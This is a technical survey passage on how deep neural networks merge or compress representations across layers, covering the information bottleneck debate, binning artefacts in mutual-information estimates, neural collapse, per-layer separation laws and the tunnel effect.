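In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied what very deep networks do when the training data hardly constrain them. They trained networks to reproduce their input, using a single image of a handwritten 7. A network can fit this example by copying whatever it receives or by producing the same 7 for every input. The second solution, a constant function, merges all possible inputs.

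Convolutional networks with up to about five layers learned to copy new images fairly accurately, except near the borders. Networks of intermediate depth returned mainly the edges of shapes, and a network with 20 layers produced the 7 for every input. Single-layer fully connected networks copied the part of a new image that resembled the training image and turned the rest into noise. Deep fully connected networks learned the constant function, as the 20-layer convolutional network did.

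The researchers then classified digits by comparing each layer's activations with those for labelled images. In an untrained 20-layer convolutional network, this method stopped working after about the sixth layer. In some trained networks, accuracy fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. Later layers cannot recover discarded information, so the middle layers must still have contained the information behind this rise, but in a form that this simple classifier could not use.

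Vanishing gradients do not fully explain the constant function. Fully connected networks already tended towards it with three hidden layers, even though training still changed the weights of every layer. A lack of width was not the cause either, because 20-layer convolutional networks with 1,024 channels (pattern detectors) per layer still produced the same output for every input.

More data helped. With 60,000 digits, a constant output no longer fits the training set, and a 20-layer convolutional network learned to copy even images that were not digits. Ten-layer fully connected networks copied new digits but still failed on other patterns. Great depth therefore makes excessive merging more likely, but not inevitable, when a network can fit the training data that way.

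### Skip connections, normalisation and very deep networks

Skip connections let the input bypass the transformations in some layers. When Zhang and colleagues added one around every two layers of their fully connected networks, the networks tended strongly to copy their input rather than produce a constant output. The copies still became noisier with depth.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed how skip connections affect networks with random weights. For tanh and several related functions, the correlation between two inputs still approaches a fixed value, but at a polynomial rate instead of an exponential one. For example, a difference that shrinks by 20% per layer falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size after 100 layers, while one that shrinks in proportion to 1/l, where l is the number of layers, is still at 1%. Skip connections therefore slow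 the merging of inputs but do not make it selective.

Their analysis left out batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's values to a fixed mean and spread over a batch of images. In principle, this counteracts the ordered phase by removing what all the images have in common and magnifying what remains. Schoenholz and colleagues list it among the methods that help signals travel through deep networks. But batch normalisation also magnifies irrelevant differences, and it cannot separate images whose activations are exactly equal.

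In *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), networks with neither skip connections nor scaling adjusted to their depth collapsed more often the deeper they were. In a collapsed network, the representations of all inputs lay along nearly a single direction. The collapse was already present after one training step, so it came from the random initial weights, not from later training.

The collapse can also be abrupt. *Depth-Dependent Hidden-State Collapse in Dynamical System Autoencoders for LiDAR Point-Cloud Classification* (2026) describes networks that compress laser-scan data. Classifiers worked well on the representations from networks of depth one to four. At depth five, the activations varied by only about 0.00001, and the classifiers did no better than always choosing the most common class. One classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that only compare values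 with thresholds. The small size of the differences should not have reduced its accuracy much, which suggests that the remaining variation had little to do with the classes.

Width can offset some of the effect of depth. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks without nonlinear functions and calculated how quickly differences within a class shrink relative to those between classes. In wide networks, the total reduction depends on the number of layers divided by the width. On the same data, 10 layers of 1,000 units should therefore draw the samples of a class together about as much as 20 layers of 2,000 units.

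## The information bottleneck claim and its tests

Width, depth and the training method all affect which samples the layers of a finished network have merged. The information bottleneck theory led to a bolder claim, that during training the layers first learn the labels and then, over a much longer period, lose the details of the input that the labels do not depend on. This loss is supposed to explain why deep networks generalise.

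### The objective

Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general way to summarise data. Given an input X and a label Y, the aim is to find the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The objective penalises information in T about the input and rewards information about the label. One bit about the label offsets β bits about the input, where β is unrelated to the exponent β for state sizes. T cannot contain more information about the label than about the input, so if β is below 1, the best solution is for T to keep no information about the input.

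With β = 4, the objective for the earlier example of eight images, four of a 3 and four of an 8, is 3 − 4 = −1 if every image has its own state. Grouping the images into four pairs, each with a single label, gives 2 − 4 = −2, and using one state per label gives 1 − 4 = −3, the lowest value. If two of the four pairs contain both a 3 and an 8, the objective is 2 − 2 = 0, the same as when all the images share one state.

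When inputs only make a label more or less probable, the best T can involve chance as well. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, give the optimal rule for assigning an input x to a state t:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · exp(−β · D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)])

Here D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. An input is most likely to be assigned to a common state whose members have nearly the same label probabilities as it does. A larger β gives more weight to differences in these probabilities.

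In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed treating each layer of a deep network as such a T. We can then plot a layer as a point on the "information plane", with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, and track it during training. Compression is a fall in I(X;T), which moves the point to the left.

### Fitting, then compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divide training into two phases. In the short fitting phase, the layers gain information about the labels. In the compression phase, which takes up most of training, they lose information about the input. After training, the layers lie on or close to the best trade-off that the information bottleneck allows. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believe that compression "is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

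Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also propose a cause for this loss of information. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of samples. Early in training, different batches mostly produce similar changes. Once the training error is low, the average change is small compared with how much the changes vary between batches, and the weights wander almost at random, like a diffusing particle. In their account, this wandering makes the layers as uninformative about the input as they can be without raising the training error.

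Diffusion would also explain why depth helps, because the time it takes to lose information this way grows exponentially with the amount lost. In suitable units, losing 6 units in one layer would take e⁶ steps, or about 403. Three layers losing 2 units each, one after another, would take only 3e² steps, or about 22.

### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested their ideas on a task small enough that they could list every possible input. Each input had 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, and the label was one of two classes. The pattern almost completely determined the label, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. The networks had up to seven layers of tanh units, narrowing from 12 units to 2. To measure the information, they divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and counted which combinations of bins the 4,096 patterns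 produced. They repeated the experiment with 50 sets of random starting weights and training samples.

In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) rose for a few hundred epochs. I(X;T) then fell slowly until about epoch 10,000. The gradients became mostly random around epoch 350, about when this compression started. A network with one hidden layer still had little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers had practically all of it within 400.

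When training used only 5% of the patterns, about 205, the fitting phase looked much the same, but compression then removed a good deal of information about the label. Because the researchers measured I(T;Y) over all 4,096 patterns, this loss meant worse predictions for patterns outside the training set. They call this overfitting and attribute it largely to compression. So even in the original experiment, compression was selective only when there was enough training data.

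Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby expected the same phases in larger networks. On MNIST, however, they checked only that the gradients became mostly random, and did not measure the information in the layers.

### Why the true value is infinite or constant

The main difficulty with these results is that I(X;T), the quantity on the horizontal axis, should not have changed. Suppose the input is a real number between 0 and 1. Each decimal place takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to specify, and there are infinitely many of them. A tanh unit that receives this number through a nonzero weight gives a different output for every input. Its exact output therefore determines every decimal place of the input, and I(X;T) is infinite whether the weight is 0.001 or 1,000.

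With M different samples, I(X;T) cannot exceed log₂ M, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns. As explained earlier, a tanh network almost always stays at this maximum throughout training, while a ReLU network can fall below it.

Researchers have to measure something other than T to get a value that changes in a tanh network. Binning replaces T with a coarser variable T′, whose entropy is at most d·log₂ m bits for d units with m bins each. A layer of two units with 30 bins each has 900 possible combinations, so the estimate cannot exceed about 9.8 bits even if all 4,096 representations are different. Adding random noise before the measurement has a similar effect because it hides small differences between representations.

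Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed that measured compression depends on the choice of bins. When they repeated the original tanh experiment with bins that were narrower near −1 and 1, where the tanh curve is nearly flat, compression disappeared in most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers near the output lost some, at the very end of training, when rounding made some activations identical.

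When binning or noise is added only for measurement, the estimates need not obey the data processing inequality, because the next layer receives the original activations and not the binned or noisy ones. Two networks that compute the same function can also have different information estimates. Suppose the input follows a standard normal distribution, a hidden unit multiplies it by 8, and we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to measure the information. The estimate is about 3 bits. If we divide the first weight by 8 and multiply the next one by 8, the network gives exactly the same outputs and generalises equally well, but the estimate falls to 0.5 bits.

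### Saturation in a single unit

A small example shows how binning can produce compression. A unit receives one of eight inputs, −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which have an entropy of 3 bits, and multiplies it by a weight that grows during training. If it is a tanh unit, its activations are sorted into 30 equal bins from −1 to 1. If it is a ReLU unit, they are sorted into 100 equal bins from 0 to 10, its highest activation.

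| Weight | Occupied bins, tanh | Binned information, tanh | Occupied bins, ReLU | Binned information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 5 | 2 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8 bits | 5 | 2 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 1 bit | 5 | 2 bits |

At a weight of 0.02, the tanh unit's activations are all close to zero and share one or two bins. At a weight of 1, each input falls in its own bin. At a weight of 5, the unit is saturated, and its activations are all within 0.014 of −1 or 1, so they fall into the two outermost bins. The binned estimate of the information therefore rises and then falls as the weight grows. On the information plane, this would look like fitting followed by compression, although the eight activations differ at every weight and the true information is always 3 bits.

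The ReLU unit turns all four negative inputs into zero, which loses information regardless of how the activations are binned. The positive activations move further apart as the weight grows. Saxe and colleagues calculated the same effect for a normally distributed input. The information in the binned tanh unit rose and then fell towards 1 bit, while in the ReLU unit it kept rising.

Weights usually do grow in this way. A tanh unit with small weights works in the nearly straight part of its curve, where it can compute little more than a weighted sum. For the network to learn a more complicated rule, the weights have to grow until some units reach the curved or flat parts.

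### Changing the activation function and the batches

If saturation causes the compression, networks with ReLU units should not show it. Saxe and colleagues used the original code to reproduce the two phases with tanh, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They also trained larger networks on MNIST and used a different estimator, which assumes a small amount of noise is added to each activation. The tanh layers compressed, but in the ReLU network only the output layer did, and its units saturate at both ends. The MNIST results came from a single training run.

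They found two problems with the claim that diffusion causes compression. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before when they computed every weight change from the whole training set, which removes the randomness. In ReLU networks, the gradients became mostly random without any compression. The original argument also has a gap. Random wandering may spread out the weights that different training runs reach, but this does not mean that the weights from any one run make its layers uninformative about the input.

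While Saxe and colleagues' paper was under review for a 2018 conference, the original authors wrote on the public review site that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). They also presented a ReLU network that had both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers, but another group later found both phases in the disputed network using its own estimator.

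Further experiments did not settle the matter. Drawing on a review by Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues list 21 studies that looked for the compression phase. Six found it, six did not, and nine had mixed results. The studies used different networks, activation functions and estimators, so a simple count of their results means little.

### Noise as part of the network

The binned estimates fell in a regular way even if the true information was constant, so something in the layers must have caused the fall. Goldfeld and colleagues studied the cause with networks that add random noise to every hidden unit, both during training and in use. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* contrasts this with earlier work, which applied noise or binning only when measuring the information. Noise inside the network makes I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights, and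 the data processing inequality holds because the noise passes on to later layers. With little noise, the networks learned representations similar to those of ordinary networks.

I(X;T) fell during training in some of these networks but not in others, and in both cases it closely followed how tightly the representations clustered. As in the earlier example of a single noisy tanh unit, this was because the noise hid the differences between inputs with the same label. Goldfeld and colleagues then found that ordinary networks without noise also formed clusters by class. They argue that the earlier binned estimates had been measuring this clustering.

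This makes the 2017 observation meaningful again, as a sign of geometric compression, in which the representations become less spread out. A network can draw samples of a class together without losing the differences between them. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence (2025)* develops the connection mathematically. It gives an upper limit on the unneeded information in a representation, and this limit depends on how much samples of the same class vary.

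The method is hard to apply to wide layers because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of units. For one of their plots, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that they would need 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within 10% of the plot's vertical scale. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples made no difference.

### When the input determines the label

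The claim that layers settle at different points along the best trade-off has a separate problem, which better measurements would not fix. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies the case in which each input has exactly one correct label, as in most image classification.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so that H(Y) is 3.32 bits. A representation T that contains only the label has 3.32 bits of information about both the input and the label. If T contains less information about the input, it loses at least one bit of label information for each bit removed. If T contains more, it gains no label information, because it already has all 3.32 bits. The curve of best trade-offs is therefore a straight diagonal line up to 3.32 bits, followed by a flat line.

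As a result, for every β above 1, the T that optimises the objective contains only the label, so changing β does not lead to other points on the curve. If β is exactly 1, every point on the diagonal is equally good.

Some of the best solutions are also useless as explanations. For example, a representation that reveals the correct label for a random half of the inputs and is blank for the rest has 1.66 bits of information about both the input and the label, so it lies exactly on the curve. It meets the theory's requirements without extracting any useful features from the images.

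The same reasoning applies to the layers of an accurate network. If its final output contains nearly all the label information, the data processing inequality implies that every earlier layer contains at least as much. The layers can then differ in how much they keep about the input but hardly at all in how well they predict the label, so there is no real trade-off between the two from layer to layer.

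Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby restricted their analysis to labels that the input does not fully determine. But Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that their own results hold approximately when the input leaves little uncertainty about the label, and in the 2017 task it left only about 0.01 bits.

### Exact calculation in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the measurement problem by rounding every activation to one of 2⁸ = 256 values before passing it to the next layer, both during and after training. Because the network itself used these rounded values, the researchers could calculate the information exactly by counting.

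They trained such networks on the 4,096-pattern task, 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. The output layer went through fitting and compression in both kinds of network. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, but the information in the layers before it stayed nearly constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer had a compression phase. These results support Saxe and colleagues on hidden ReLU layers, but also show that compression in the 2017 experiment was not entirely an artefact of binning.

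The researchers then trained a ReLU network on MNIST with four narrow hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. This time they saw small compression phases in hidden layers around epoch 1,500. The network was only about 90% accurate, because all the information about a digit had to pass through two units. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, but nearly all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training.

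The layers of the wider networks, which are closer to those in practical use, distinguished all the images even with activations rounded to 256 values. This is a problem for any version of the theory that depends on lost information. When activations were rounded to only 16 values, the layers of the tanh and ReLU networks on the 4,096-pattern task lost more information, but the networks also fitted the data less well. The bins in the earlier studies were similarly coarse, so they probably hid differences that the networks were using.

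### Compression without generalisation, and the reverse

If compression explains generalisation, the two should occur together. Saxe and colleagues tested this in linear networks, where assuming a fixed level of noise let them calculate the information exactly. None of the networks compressed. Some generalised well and others overfitted badly, although their paths on the information plane were similar. The researchers also trained tanh networks on 30% of the 4,096 patterns, and these networks overfitted while they compressed.

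Lee and Jo (2021), in *Information Flows of Diverse Autoencoders*, studied networks that reconstruct their input instead of predicting a label. They estimated information from the similarities between samples, without binning. With this estimator, the information in a single sigmoid unit did not fall as its weights grew, so saturation alone should not produce compression.

On MNIST, a basic autoencoder with 50 hidden units first gained information about the input and then lost some. A deeper one did the same in its three innermost layers. When Lee and Jo trained the deeper network on only 6,000 of the 60,000 images, it reconstructed new images much worse than the training images, and no layer compressed. Taken alone, this result supports a link between compression and generalisation, but tanh classifiers trained on little data did compress.

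An autoencoder with a penalty on active units compressed more strongly than the basic one. Three other types did not compress at all, but still reconstructed new images about as well as the training images. One used the same weights for encoding and decoding, one encoded each image as a normal distribution, and one used the labels to organise its narrowest layer.

The design with shared weights is the most convincing counterexample. In the design that used distributions, the estimate for the narrowest layer stayed at about 6.6 bits, the highest value possible for a batch of 100 images, so the estimator could not have detected changes above that limit. Lee and Jo add that the absence of a compression phase doesn't mean that a network keeps all the information. One network may gain too much information and then lose some, while another gains it steadily until it reaches the same final amount.

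It is also harder to say what compression should remove in an autoencoder, because an autoencoder has to reproduce details that a classifier can ignore, such as the slant of a digit. In the basic autoencoder, the hidden layer's information about the input and about the output fell together.

### Estimates in larger networks

Most estimators of mutual information fail on large layers because they need too many samples. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, tried to avoid this by compressing the data first. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a small amount of noise after each layer. They then reduced each image to four numbers with an autoencoder, reduced each layer's activations to four numbers, and estimated the mutual information between the two.

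They found that information about the input rose and fell several times, with no clear, large-scale compression phase. The number of rises and falls seemed to vary between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. In the original theory, compression begins only after the network has mostly finished reducing its error.

The summaries may have missed some of the relevant information. Butakov and colleagues proved that a summary that reconstructs the data as accurately as possible for its size can still lose any amount of the information of interest, because a detail can matter to the label but barely affect the reconstruction. Four numbers are also too few to capture the roughly 13 independent ways in which handwritten digits vary.

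Other estimates for large networks do show both phases, fitting and compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports that Wickstrøm and colleagues found them in VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, using an estimator based on similarities between samples. The estimates satisfied the data processing inequality in all but one layer.

Spiridonov and colleagues chose a measure that is easier to compute. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and asked how well a simple decoder could reconstruct the small patches of input that a layer receives from the layer's output. Their score is the fraction of the variation in these patches that the decoder recovers:

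R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the patches)

In seven of the networks, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Whether a layer had enough output units for the variation in its input explained the scores better than depth did. Layers with enough units scored close to 1 wherever they were in the network, and layers with too few scored lower. Trained layers kept more information than layers with random weights in some networks and less in others.

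These scores come from trained networks, so they cannot show whether a compression phase occurred during training. They also measure only what a restricted decoder can reconstruct, which is less than the full mutual information. They matter here mainly because a low score in a deep layer may reflect the network's shape more than anything it has learned.

### A generalised bottleneck

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, responded to these problems by changing the objective to use synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Neither bit alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If the label instead copies the first bit, the synergy is zero.

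They replace the cost I(X;T) with an average over the N input features:

(1/2N) Σ_i [I(X^(−i);Q) + I(X^i;Q)]

Here X^i is a single input feature, X^(−i) is all the others, and Q is a variable built from the network's outputs and the labels, with more weight given to outputs that match the labels. The cost function is low when neither X^i nor X^(−i) carries much information about Q.

With this measure, compression appeared for five activation functions, including tanh and ReLU, while the standard measure showed it only for tanh. Compression also appeared in ResNets (convolutional networks with skip connections) that had 20 to 110 layers and were trained on CIFAR-10. When the researchers applied the standard measure to the output layer of these ResNets, it showed little or no compression. They estimated the information by binning but report similar results with another method.

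The new cost depends only on the inputs, the outputs and the labels, so it does not describe hidden layers, and each training run gives one path instead of one per layer. Westphal and colleagues assume in a proof that Q is identical to the labels once training accuracy is perfect. Under this assumption, the final cost depends only on the data, so every network that fits the training set ends up with the same value, whatever its hidden layers have discarded and however well it generalises. Compression in this sense can still help describe how the outputs change during training, but it does not support the original claim about hidden layers.

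### Output layers and hidden layers

The two-phase description holds up best for output layers. Lorenzen and colleagues found both phases there with both activation functions when they calculated the information exactly, and saturation explains why. The output layer of a classifier usually produces a probability for each class. Midway through training, two images of a 7 might receive probabilities of 0.91 and 0.98 for the correct class, which still differ after rounding to 256 values. Later, both probabilities are so close to 1 that they round to the same value.

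But this compression cannot explain generalisation. It happens because training pushes the outputs towards the labels, and a network that fits random labels must do the same on its training images.

There is good evidence for a fitting phase in hidden layers, at least in those that do not already have all the label information at the start. Some hidden layers, mainly narrow ones or those with saturating units, later go through a compression phase, but many accurate networks have no such phase. Compression does not require randomness in training, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. In its account of the debate, *Conjugate Learning Theory (2026)* likewise notes that networks can generalise without clear compression and compress while generalising poorly.

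One experiment supports a weaker version of the claim. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the correct answer and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's total information about the input, I(X;T), did not fall. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones increased. The layer selectively discarded irrelevant information, but it did so during fitting rather than in a separate phase afterwards. Measuring I(X;T) alone would not have revealed this.

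## How same-class samples draw together from layer to layer

Much of the dispute over compression came from rounding activations into bins, because the bin width determined which activations counted as equal. We can measure distances between representations without bins, so we can tell whether a layer places images of the same digit closer together than the previous layer did, even if no two images ever produce the same activations.

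### Two kinds of scatter

Let h be a sample's representation in a layer, μ_c the average representation of its class, and μ the average over all samples. Two quantities describe the layer:

within-class scatter = average of |h − μ_c|²

between-class scatter = average of |μ_c − μ|²

The within-class scatter and the between-class scatter add up to the total scatter, the average of |h − μ|². Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, measure compression by the scatter ratio, which is the within-class scatter divided by the between-class scatter. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) describes how a layer can improve such a ratio by moving the class averages apart or by concentrating each class around its average. Multiplying all activations by the same number does not change the ratio,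 so it avoids a problem with the noise-based information estimates, which changed when the weights were merely rescaled.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a related measure that they call separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

The matrices Σ_W and Σ_B describe the within-class and between-class scatter in each direction. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which exists even when Σ_B has no ordinary inverse, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With two classes, D measures within-class scatter only along the line joining the two class averages, while the scatter ratio includes it in every direction.

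In one example, a layer of two units represents four samples of class A as (−4, 0), (−2, 0), (−3, 6) and (−3, −6), and four of class B as (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 6) and (3, −6). The next layer copies the first activation and divides the second by 6.

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class scatter | 18.5 | 1 |
| Between-class scatter | 9 | 9 |
| Scatter ratio | 2.06 | 0.11 |
| Separation fuzziness | 0.056 | 0.056 |
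| Samples whose nearest neighbour has the other label | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The second layer draws the samples of each class closer together, but all eight samples have different states in both layers, so the mutual information with the input stays at 3 bits. In both layers we can classify every sample correctly by checking whether the first activation is positive, so the second layer doesn't make the classes any easier to separate.

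### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens to these distances when training continues after the network labels practically all its training images correctly, a period they call the terminal phase. The training error can no longer fall, but the loss can, because the usual loss function penalises any probability below 1 for the correct class.

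They trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using three families of convolutional network: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. For each combination of dataset and network they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest test error. At intervals during training, they passed the training images through the network and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output. Four things happened together as training went on:

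- The within-class scatter shrank towards zero, so all images of a class approached their class average.
- The class averages became equally long, measured from the overall average, and spread out at equal angles that were as wide as possible.
- The output layer's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as the class average.
- The network's decision came to agree with a simple rule, which assigns an image to the class with the nearest average.

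With C classes, the cosine of the angle between two class averages, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/(C−1). The angle therefore approaches 180 degrees for two classes, 120 degrees for three, and about 96 degrees for ten.

Neural collapse describes the last layer's activations on the training images, and the way training works suggests why it is limited to these. The loss depends directly on the last layer's activations, and giving two cat images the same activations is a simple way to make both produce a probability of 1 for "cat". Earlier layers only have to produce something later layers can use. Training applies no loss to images outside the training set, so nothing forces a new cat image to produce the same activations. Training would push training images with the same label together just as much if the labels were random.

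Training also only approaches collapse in the limit. At any finite time, the activations of images in the same class still differ slightly, and those differences may carry detail about the individual images.

### A constant factor per layer

He and Su looked at how the classes separate on the way to the last layer. They trained feed-forward ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST and calculated the separation fuzziness of the training images after each layer. It followed a simple rule:

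D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

Here D_0 is the fuzziness of the raw pixels, D_l is the fuzziness after l layers, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If we plot the logarithm of D against the layer number, the points lie almost exactly on a straight line. In nine networks trained with three optimisers, the correlations between the two ranged from −0.997 to −1.

In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every 3.5 layers. At this rate, about 2% of the original fuzziness remains at the last hidden layer. Each layer removes about 18% of the remaining fuzziness, so later layers remove less in absolute terms. The first layer removes 18% of the original fuzziness, while the nineteenth removes about 0.5% of it.

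The pattern forms gradually during training. Before training, fuzziness can rise with depth. Early in training, the shallow layers improve faster, and the deep ones catch up later. In the 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear around epoch 100 and became clearer up to epoch 600. The line appears earlier in training than neural collapse.

According to He and Su, one reason equal factors are useful is that, for a given total reduction, they make the network least sensitive to equal disturbances in all layers. Suppose two layers together reduce the fuzziness to 1/16 of its original value, and a disturbance of the weights adds 0.01 to each layer's factor. If both factors are 1/4, the total rises from 0.0625 to 0.0676. If they are 1/2 and 1/8, it rises to 0.0689. This doesn't explain how training produces equal factors.

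The same regularity appeared on CIFAR-10, with unequal class sizes, and in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG. In networks with skip connections it held only from block to block, where a block is the group of layers that a skip connection bypasses. It did not appear in networks without batch normalisation or in the language model BERT. "Law" is therefore a strong word for this regularity, although the regularity describes many trained image classifiers well.

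Adding layers did not always reduce the final fuzziness. It was higher in the 20-layer networks than in the 8-layer ones, because ρ was closer to 1. Final fuzziness was lowest with 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, so harder datasets needed more layers. Wider layers helped up to a point. Layers of 20 units separated the classes poorly, which He and Su attribute to a lack of room for useful features.

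### Deriving a rate in linear networks

Theorists have derived a constant factor per layer only for simplified networks. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proved that the scatter ratio falls by at least a constant factor per layer in networks without nonlinear functions. Wang and colleagues later gave both upper and lower limits on the factor, under these assumptions:

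- All classes have the same number of training samples, n.
- The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are samples. They all have a length of about 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other.
- The network fits the training labels exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so.
- Successive layers are balanced, meaning that they stretch their inputs by matching amounts.
- Apart from a few directions that carry the classes, each hidden layer multiplies every direction by about the same small number ε.

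The factor follows from how much the network has to stretch each direction. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 1/√n. The network must turn this average into a target of length 1, so it has to stretch the class directions by √n in total. If the L layers share the work equally, each stretches them by n^(1/2L), which multiplies the between-class scatter by n^(1/L). Differences within a class lie in the other directions, so each layer multiplies the within-class scatter by ε². The scatter ratio therefore changes from one layer to the next by a factor of about

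ε² / n^(1/L)

With 100 samples per class, ten layers and ε = 0.3, the factor is about 0.06. The theorem also gives a lower bound on how far apart the directions of the class means are, and this bound rises linearly with depth.

Real photographs do not satisfy the assumptions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image, so the images cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Perpendicular inputs also mean that two cats are no more alike than a cat and a ship, so the theorem would also hold for randomly assigned labels. The theorem requires ε² to be at most n^(1/L)/16, so it covers only networks whose scatter ratio falls at every layer to roughly one sixteenth of its previous value or less. This is a much steeper fall than the 18% per layer in He and Su's 20-layer network, although they measured fuzziness, not the scatter ratio.

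Wang and colleagues see the theory mainly as a model of the deeper layers. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they compared a seven-layer ReLU network with a hybrid of three ReLU layers followed by four linear ones. In both, a linear classifier could label the training images almost perfectly from the activations of the early layers. The remaining layers, whether linear or ReLU, then compressed the classes in a similar way.

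He and Su use a different ratio, which is why this seems to conflict with their claim that nonlinear functions are crucial to their law because linear maps leave the fuzziness roughly unchanged. In the example with eight samples, the second layer, which is linear, reduces the scatter ratio almost twentyfold without changing the fuzziness. A linear layer can easily shrink directions unrelated to the classes. It is harder to reduce the overlap between classes along the directions that separate them, and the nonlinear layers seem to do this.

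### Clusters that form late and suddenly

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, found that same-class images draw together very unevenly across the layers of ResNet152, a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet. They took 90,000 training images from 300 classes, found each image's 30 nearest neighbours in every layer they examined, and calculated what fraction of these neighbours shared its label. With 300 equally common classes, this fraction would be about 0.003 by chance.

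The fraction stayed low for most of the network, at 0.10 by layer 142, then jumped to 0.72 over the last few layers. Doimo and colleagues repeated the test on ten other networks, including VGGs, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, and found that the fraction always rose sharply near the end. They compare the change to nucleation, the process in which crystals suddenly form in a liquid.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for density peaks, which are regions where many image representations lie close together. The pixels had two large peaks, one of mostly light images and one of mostly dark images. The first 34 layers removed this division, which is useless for classification, and left a single peak. By layer 97 there were two peaks again, one mainly of animals and the other mainly of artefacts. These two peaks still held 97% of the images at layer 142. They then split into smaller groups, such as insects,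 birds, ships and buildings, and finally into single classes.

The choice of dataset explains part of the difference from He and Su's results. ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy, in which a dog breed falls under dogs, mammals and animals. According to Doimo and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 lack such a hierarchy, and their representations change much more smoothly from layer to layer. He and Su tested their law on small datasets of this kind.

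The same change also affects the measures differently. An image's nearest neighbours, like the scatter ratio, depend on distances in all directions, and they can change all at once when a gradual shift makes other images of the same class slightly closer than the rest. In the eight-sample example, half the samples had a nearest neighbour with the wrong label in one layer and none did in the next, while the fuzziness stayed the same. Classes can therefore separate steadily by one measure and cluster abruptly by another, although nobody has shown that both happen in ResNet152.

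### The tunnel effect

If the classes are already easy to separate partway through a network, the remaining layers may do little except compress. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues tested this in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute one weighted sum per class from a layer's activations. Researchers train a probe without changing the network, to measure how easily the classes can be separated at that layer.

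They found that probe accuracy rose over the early layers and then levelled off. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The table gives the layer at which the probes first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CINIC-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not tested | not tested |
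| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
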